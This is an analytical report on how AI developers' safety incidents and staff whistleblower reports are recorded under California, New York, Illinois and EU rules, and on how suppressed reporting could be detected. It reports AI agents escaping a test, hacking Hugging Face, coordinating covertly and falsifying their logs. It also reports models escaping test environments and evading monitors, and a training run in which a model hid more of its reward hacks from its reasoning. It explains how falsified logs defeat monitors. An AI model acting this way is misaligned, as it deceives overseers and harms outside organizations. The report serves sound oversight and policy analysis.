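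- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

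Only the last kind can be a near miss, because the others require actual harm. The whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of weights that causes only property loss. A covered employee may therefore be responsible for preventing incidents that the company has no duty to report.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, so Cal OES's records may not include the most urgent notices.

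Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under SB 53, the portal must collect the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The portal does not have to collect a severity grade, although the reasons should show which of the four kinds of incident occurred. The reporter is usually a company, so the report need not show which employee or team first noticed the problem.

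The form also does not have to include the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline depends on it. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and the developer reports it on 20 April. The report is on time only if the developer discovered the incident on or after 5 April. Unless the developer volunteers the date, Cal OES cannot tell from the form whether the developer was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

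Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but smaller frontier developers face no such penalty. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries may provide useful context, but they describe risks the company chose to assess and do not list events.

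### Break-ins that fell below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

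Three of the four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The deception category comes closer to fitting the incident, because the agents falsified logs. It is debatable whether a hacking test is an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception, but the incident would also have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Even if every developer had obeyed the law, Cal OES could therefore have received no reports during a summer in which models from three developers broke into other organizations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing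 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

The Hugging Face incident also shows how hard it can be to date a discovery. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, while the agents gained internet access between June and July. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Axios, OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The reporting delay would differ by weeks depending on whether the company counted from the first irregular activity or from the day it recognized its own agents.

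California may widen the definition. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that include expanded incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and state power to order emergency shutdowns. They are not yet law. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. If the state starts to require reports of less serious incidents, the number of reports will rise and their average severity will fall, even if models behave no differently.

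### What California will publish

The public cannot obtain individual incident reports or covered employees' disclosures through California's public records law. Beginning in January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary, anonymized and aggregated, of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for the employee reports it has reviewed. As of August 2026, the state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no incident summary as filed.

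SB 53 does not require either summary to give severity or reporting delays. The agencies could include both, but they are not allowed to reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity or public safety. With only a few developers and perhaps a few incidents, even a table of dates and types could make it easy to guess which company was involved.

The summaries will also leave out some reports. Cal OES must review what developers submit but need not review reports from the public, and its summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General's summary will not cover disclosures that stay within a company. Each summary covers cases reviewed since the previous one, so a backlog could move an incident from one year's figures to the next.

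Employees could in principle expose incidents that a developer failed to report. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 is legally protected when telling the authorities. An official who could compare the Attorney General's files with those of Cal OES might find an incident that appears only in the Attorney General's, but an outsider who had only aggregated figures from each office could not.

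LawAI also doubts that reports will have much effect, because Cal OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Employees who share these doubts may decide that reporting is not worth the risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the act's definitions are close to California's but its reporting deadline is much shorter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. They must also notify law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent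 risk of death or serious injury.

The New York rule makes it harder for a company to delay a report by postponing its formal conclusion. But under either state's rule, an analyst needs to know when the company learned the relevant facts, and the company may be the only one that knows this.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish an anonymized summary every year starting in January 2028. It may also write rules that require more information after an incident, so it could collect the discovery dates and severity grades that California's form lacks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

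Illinois has passed a similar law. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates as 1 January 2027 for the disclosure and whistleblower duties and a year later for the audit duties.

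One incident may therefore produce several reports with different delays. If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 4 January, it must tell New York and Illinois by noon on 7 January but can wait until 19 January to tell California. Anyone who added up the states' figures would count the incident three times.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed similar duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable models. These providers must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers who break these rules.

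Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike California's definition, this one includes serious harm to a single person.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

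| Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines follow urgency more than severity, since providers have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. But under the code, reports should also give the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the incident's start and end dates, or the best estimates of these. This would give the AI Office much more information than California's four items. The code also expects providers to include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its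 chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models.

The incident reports come from companies, so they do not show how willing employees are to speak up. Individuals can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Act to the AI Office through a confidential tool that the Commission opened in November 2025. The Act does not require the office to publish how many incident reports it receives.

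### What developers promise their own staff

Some developers had set up internal channels before California required them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. The officer was to tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends. A board told about trends could notice a fall in reports, but the policy did not specify what information about trends the board should receive.

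OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in the same month. Employees could go to managers, legal staff or personnel staff, or use an anonymous hotline. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 stated that employees had whistleblower protections if they warned government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much larger companies whose general codes of conduct also cover matters such as harassment and conflicts of interest. If a company combines reports on all these matters in one total, a drop of a few dozen AI safety reports would be hard to see among thousands of others.

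These policies explain how to report a concern but do not commit the companies to publishing how many they receive. Any published figures would be hard to compare unless the companies counted the same kinds of report.

### Monitors that flag model behaviour

Developers can also find problems without relying on an employee to report them. An automated monitor, often another AI model, reads what a model or agent does and sometimes its written reasoning. The monitor scores each session by how suspicious it looks, and people review sessions that score above a threshold.

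Each alert can record the exact time, the model's version and the task it was working on. Because the monitor is automated, fear of losing a job cannot reduce the number of alerts, but the number still depends on the threshold for flagging a session. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a month, 20 of which contain serious misbehaviour. At one threshold it catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 500 harmless sessions. At a stricter threshold it catches 12 and wrongly flags 100. The number of alerts drops from 516 to 112, although the models behave as before. The share of alerts that reviewers confirm rises from about 3% to 11%, which could look like a change in severity.

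Suspicion scores also don't measure harm. A monitor may give a very high score to an agent that read a forbidden but unimportant file, and a middling score to one that was quietly copying passwords. To get a severity mix, the developer needs reviewers to grade confirmed events by their actual or possible consequences, using the same scale over time.

Monitors can miss misbehaviour too. A monitor that relies on activity logs may overlook agents that falsify those logs, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. OpenAI had signs of irregular activity weeks before the attack, so a lack of signals was not the only problem.

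Monitors track models and don't show how managers respond to warnings. After the attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate 18 days of agent activity. Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident. Employees could know a lot about both, so monitors cannot replace employee reporting channels.

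### Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm or nearly done so. Anyone can submit a report anonymously to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one incident. Most of the material comes from news articles. An entry records when the incident happened, when the articles appeared, and when someone submitted them. The delays between these dates mostly reflect how long journalists and volunteers took to notice the incident.

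The database does not apply one severity scale to all its entries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has classified some of them by whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or might have occurred. Researchers at MIT have used a language model to grade the severity of harm in the same incidents. Such grades can change when the classifier or its instructions change, so an analyst who compares years should use the same classifier and instructions for every year.

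The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies less on volunteers. It automatically searches news from around the world and separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The number of entries therefore depends on how much journalists write about AI. If journalists lose interest in a common type of failure, its count will fall even if the failure happens as often as before.

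These databases help outsiders check for failures that affect the public, but they are much less useful for failures inside a company. The Hugging Face attack became public because it damaged another organization and OpenAI disclosed its role. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, journalists might never have learned of the incident.

### The recorded facts by channel

The table covers what each channel's rules or usual practice provide. An organization may choose to record more.

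| Channel | Severity | Reporter's team or role | Anonymity | Date of event | Date of report | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal channels under SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Reporter may withhold name | Not required | Known in practice, because monthly updates are due | Officers and directors, at least quarterly |
| Developers' reports to Cal OES | Kind of incident only | No; the company reports | Does not apply | Yes, but not date of discovery | Known to Cal OES | State officials; public sees annual totals from 2027 |
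| Employees' reports to California's Attorney General | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | State officials; public sees annual totals from 2027 |
| Developers' reports to New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Kind of incident; New York may ask for more | No; the company reports | Does not apply | Depends on each state's form | Known to the agencies | State officials; public sees New York's annual totals from 2028 |
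| Developers' reports to the EU's AI Office | Harm and people affected, under the code | No; the company reports | Does not apply | Start and end, under the code | Known to the AI Office | AI Office and national authorities |
| Automated monitors | Suspicion score; harm only if reviewers grade it | Model and task instead | Does not apply | Exact | Exact | The developer |
| AI Incident Database | Some entries only | Not consistently | Submitter may withhold name | Yes, sometimes approximate | Yes | Everyone |

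## Which signs of suppression AI developers' reports would show

AI developers have not committed to publishing how many safety reports their staff file, so outsiders cannot check the four signs against real figures. They can only infer what the signs would look like at these companies from other industries and from what staff have said in public. The staff's accounts make suppression a realistic possibility but do not show how common it is.

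### What staff have said about speaking up

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. People with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

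These people were afraid of the models and of what executives might do with them, which is different from being afraid to report. At least some staff must have voiced their concerns, since there were internal debates to describe. But someone who thinks executives are out of touch has little reason to file a report, even if they expect no punishment. Discouragement can therefore reduce the number of reports just as fear can, and the count alone doesn't show which one caused the drop.

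*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on the significant safety concerns of workers at some leading AI companies.

There is less evidence on how often staff keep quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers do so because they fear reputational damage. People who say nothing in a meeting may still raise the matter later, in private or through an anonymous channel, so this figure does not measure how many concerns go unreported. But people who fear looking alarmist would probably hold back small or uncertain concerns first, since those are the most likely to turn out to be nothing.

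Whistleblowers in other industries had similar worries. In at least 47% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, the whistleblower had to overcome social penalties such as a loss of standing.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, plans to publish a report that may give more direct evidence. It has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University that asks staff at six developers what keeps them from speaking up. Respondents need not name their employer and AIWI says it will not rank companies, so the results will probably describe the industry as a whole better than they describe any one developer. Staff who distrust every reporting channel may also distrust the survey.

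### Serious failures that only staff can reveal

Nobody has measured how often different failures at AI developers come to light without a report, so the table's ranking of possible reference categories is inferred from the traces each type of failure leaves.

| Event | How the company could learn of it if staff kept silent | Value as a reference category |
|---|---|---|
| A service stops working | Users complain | Good |
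| A model breaks into another organization's systems | The victim may detect it | Fairly good |
| A model escapes its test environment but harms nobody outside | Someone reviews the activity logs | Depends on how many logs the company reviews |
| A team skips or shortens a safety evaluation | An auditor compares the planned tests with the results | Poor |
| A manager plays down a risk | Hardly at all, unless the original estimate is on file | Poor |

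AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes a case from April 2025 in which insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. The managers who set such a schedule already know about it. From a report, they and perhaps the directors would learn that the people running the tests think it is dangerous. If those people are afraid to report, the schedule stays the same but their objection is missing from the reports.

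Several of the most serious failures at an AI developer are therefore like harassment, which is easier to leave unreported than a broken leg, so suppression could lower the share of reports that are serious as easily as raise it.

Small numbers make the test weaker still. Suppose a developer receives 60 reports one year and 35 the next, with six serious ones in each. The total has probably fallen by more than chance would explain, since two such totals typically differ by about ten. The serious share rises from 10% to 17%, as it should if fear removes mainly minor reports. But the standard error of that gap is

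√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 35) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, which is as large as the gap itself. Two years with the same underlying share would differ at least this much about one time in three. The developer would need roughly four times as many reports, with the same shares, before the gap reached two standard errors.

Counting only serious reports does not help much. If every kind of event had become rarer by the same proportion, the expected number of serious reports in the second year would have been 3.5, and the developer would still have received six or more about one time in seven.

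Now suppose that two of the six serious reports in the first year were about outages, which the company would have heard of anyway, and four were about skipped tests or misjudged risks. Fear then cuts the minor reports from 54 to 27 and the reports of skipped tests or misjudged risks from four to one. The company receives 30 reports, three of them serious, so the serious share is still 10%. If all four of those reports had disappeared, the share would have fallen to 7%. A developer that had recorded how each serious event came to light would at least see that reports of outages held steady while the other serious reports dropped, though with numbers this small it could not rule out chance.

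Changes in testing can look like either suppression or improvement. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments or trying to evade monitors. The incidents varied in severity, and most were not known to have caused harm. In one test with tasks it could solve only by escaping, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, cutting the number of runs from 200,000 to 100,000 would reduce the attempts from 3,000 to 1,500 without any change in the model. If a company adds such incidents to its staff's reports, the severity mix will depend mostly on which tests it ran and how often.

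The companies found these incidents by assessing and investigating their models, so the same work could provide an independent check on staff reports. A developer could sample serious incidents from its logs, use chat messages and access records to establish which ones employees noticed at the time, and count how many of those they reported. Repeating this after a fall in reports, as hospitals can with patients' records, would show whether employees had become less likely to report the incidents they noticed. The method would not work for misjudged risks, which leave no trace in a model's activity logs.

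A developer can use severity mix as a sign of suppression only if it has a grading scale that stays the same from year to year, the number of test runs, and a record of whether a staff member, a monitor or an outsider found each event.

### Teams whose job is to find failures

Reports at an AI developer probably come mainly from a few teams even when nobody is afraid to report, because safety and security staff look for failures as part of their job. A change in how concentrated the reports are may therefore reflect only a change in who does that work.

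Suppose a safety team of 20 people files 36 of a company's 60 reports, a security team files 12, and four product teams file 3 each. The table compares three changes that each reduce the total to 42.

| Situation | Reports from the safety team | All reports | Effective number of reporting teams | Reports per original or remaining safety team member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 36 | 60 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
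| Half of the safety team leaves | 18 | 42 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Fear halves reporting in the safety team | 18 | 42 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| The company disbands the safety team and spreads its members over the product teams, where they file half as many reports | – | 42 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Staff departures and fear of reporting produce the same total number of reports and the same effective number of reporters, so the developer can tell them apart only by the number of reports per person. When the company disbands the safety team, the effective number of reporters doubles, so reporting seems to have spread through the company. But the former safety staff may be filing fewer reports because they now spend half as much time looking for failures. Fear would also lower the number of reports per person, so the developer also needs to know how much testing the former safety staff still do.

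According to AIWI, OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years, and xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025. In a group that small, one resignation can remove a third or half of the reports.

Who leaves also affects the reporting rate. If the people most willing to object tend to leave first, the remaining staff will file fewer reports per person even though none of them has become more afraid. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, declined to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. A developer could avoid this problem by comparing only people who worked in the team in both years, but it would need to know who filed each report, so it could not include anonymous ones.

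People who work far from the safety team also notice failures. In another of AIWI's cases, more than 30 current and former xAI data labelers said in September 2025 that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. Some data labelers at AI developers are contractors, and LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law does not cover contractors. If a developer opens its internal channel only to the staff the law requires, the channel's figures cannot show whether other workers have stopped raising concerns.

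The same case shows why it is useful to compare companies. In 2024 xAI sent no reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, while other AI companies sent 67,000 AI-related reports. That difference is a reason to ask how xAI looked for such material. It does not prove that xAI missed anything in 2024, because a smaller company should file fewer reports and the workers' accounts came a year later.

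Outsiders face a similar difficulty with public disclosures. OpenAI accounts for 6 of the 16 anonymous cases that AIWI collected from March 2025 to February 2026, and xAI for 5. These companies may have had more problems, more staff willing to talk, or more journalists asking. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

### Reports that identify their authors

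In June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. TIME counted 11 current or former OpenAI employees among the 13. Six signatories withheld their names:

| | Gave their names | Withheld their names |
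|---|---|---|
| Still at the company | 1 | 4 |
| Had left | 6 | 2 |

One would expect this if people mainly fear their current employer. The letter mentions fear of retaliation and says that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking. But 13 people are too few to be sure of the pattern. If the six anonymous signatures had fallen at random among them, a gap at least this large would have appeared about one time in ten. The list also doesn't show how many people refused to sign even anonymously.

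AIWI compares its 16 anonymous cases from a single year with only six named ones and concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the named cases unfolded over many years and include people from Facebook and Tesla, while the anonymous ones are all disclosures to journalists, who often promise to protect their sources. AIWI also chose these 22 cases from more than 70, so the proportion of anonymous cases depends partly on its selection.

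*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* attributes the low rate of anonymity among its cases partly to drawing on lists of well-known cases, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Two of the four who sought anonymity were later identified.

Reporting anonymously may offer little protection inside an AI developer. Suppose a report mentions a test result that 40 people had seen and a decision that 25 people knew about. If only three people knew of both, the report nearly identifies its author. The most useful reports are often the most detailed, so they tend to put the reporter at the greatest risk. A worried employee may leave out the details, and investigators may then close the case for lack of information.

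A company can also try to identify who wrote an anonymous report. According to AIWI, it emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and find which employees had access to the disclosed information. AIWI does not say that OpenAI used the tool on reports to its hotline, but employees who know that such a search is possible may doubt that any detailed report can stay anonymous.

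On a small AI safety team, staff who expect their colleagues to recognize them even in anonymous reports may sign their reports or say nothing, so the anonymous share is probably the least useful of the four signs. If 14 of 35 reports are anonymous, the share is 40%, but chance alone can easily move it by eight percentage points from year to year.

A new reporting channel can raise the share of anonymous reports even if staff are no more afraid. California's new rule gives more people a way to withhold their names, so the anonymous share may rise in 2026 for that reason alone. A developer should therefore compare only reports from the same channel and the same group of staff. It could also estimate how many people knew enough to write each anonymous report. If anonymous reports increasingly concern matters that hundreds of people knew about, and rarely matters known to only five, staff in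 small groups may have stopped trusting the channel. This last test is untried, and someone independent would have to keep the estimates, because a hostile manager could use a list of possible authors to look for the reporter.

### Late discovery and waiting to leave

Reporting delay may be the easiest sign for an AI developer to measure, at least for failures by models. Activity logs can record the exact time of an event, and access records may show when an employee first opened the relevant log. With these times and the date of the report, the developer could separate the time before discovery from the time the employee waited to report.

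Even a long delay between discovering a problem and reporting it does not prove that someone was afraid to report it. An engineer may have opened the log without recognizing that an agent had escaped from its test environment, or may have spent weeks checking whether the escape was real.

Late discovery is common enough to dominate the figures on reporting delays. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working through incidents from recent months, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review had not gone as fast as the company would have liked, according to Mills. A review of old logs can make reporting delays appear to grow suddenly. If 35 ordinary reports have an average delay of six days and the company adds 20 newly discovered incidents that are 90 days old, the average rises to about 37 days, even though no employee has become more hesitant to report. The developer should therefore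 keep incidents found in reviews separate from reports that staff chose to make.

Logs are less helpful when the problem is a decision. A safety team may lose testing time gradually over several months, and nobody can say on which day the schedule went from cautious to reckless. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, 80% of the cases involved wrongdoing that continued over time. In those with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

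At least 67% of the whistleblowers in the study made their first report, inside or outside the organization, within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That timescale is far longer than the eight days typical of company hotlines. However, hotline reports include many routine complaints, and the study's 30 cases were famous ones from 1978 to 2020, none of them about AI. If an employee waited a year to report a skipped evaluation at a company that replaces its models every few months, the company might already have withdrawn the model.

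Some employees may not report a concern until they have left. Eight of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter were former employees, whereas at least 77% of the insiders in the 30 cases first reported while still working for the organization. But signing a public letter is not the same as making a first report. In AIWI's six named cases, the whistleblowers tried internal channels before external ones. The public may therefore hear of a concern months or years after the company did, so using the date of public disclosure would exaggerate the delay in reporting.

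Leaving a company does not always make it safer to speak. Under the agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized OpenAI. An employee who had waited until departure to raise a concern might therefore have stayed silent.

An internal channel that accepts reports only from current employees misses everyone who waits until after leaving, so the average delay looks shorter than it would if former staff could report. The 2024 letter asked companies for an anonymous process open to former employees as well. A developer with such a process could count the reports about past events that arrive within, say, a year of each departure, and divide them by the number of people who left, since the count alone could rise just because more people left. A rise in the rate would suggest that more people had been holding back while employed.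 The developer would also need to ask former staff whether they had already raised the matter with a manager, because a repeated report is better evidence of how managers respond than of fear.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Fear cannot reduce alerts from an automated monitor, but training can if it makes a model write less about what the monitor looks for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a task. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not become more honest in its work.

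The details come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The 61% is the fall in how often words related to hacking appeared in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

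That last figure shows that the model mentioned about 89% of its hacks at the start and 64% at the end. This drop is the nearest equivalent to a fall in reporting probability. Because the figure is a share of the hacks, not of all the tasks, it does not show by itself whether hacking became more common.

A rough calculation combines the two measures, though features associated with hacking are not a direct count of hacks. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That 10% fall is much smaller than the fall in the words, so the model may have written less about each hack it mentioned. Anyone judging the run by those words alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more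 than half, when the solutions suggest that it had increased.

In a comparable run where Google hid the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run with that pressure was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger runs.

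A model's written reasoning is only partly comparable to an employee's report. An employee who notices a problem thinks about the consequences and decides whether to tell someone, whereas a model writes its reasoning as part of doing the task and may mention a shortcut without meaning to inform anyone. The penalty did not have to frighten the model to have an effect, because training adjusts the numbers that determine its behaviour so that text which led to a penalty becomes less likely. The model was also describing its own conduct, which is closer to admitting a mistake than to reporting a colleague's.

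The two cases share a simpler mechanism, in which penalizing what someone discloses can reduce disclosure without reducing the problem. Google could detect this because it could check the model's reasoning against its solutions, and Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Such checks may become more important. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version of it. A developer that counts alerts from a monitor of written reasoning would then need to compare them with what the models did, for example by examining a random sample of finished tasks, including those that raised no alert.
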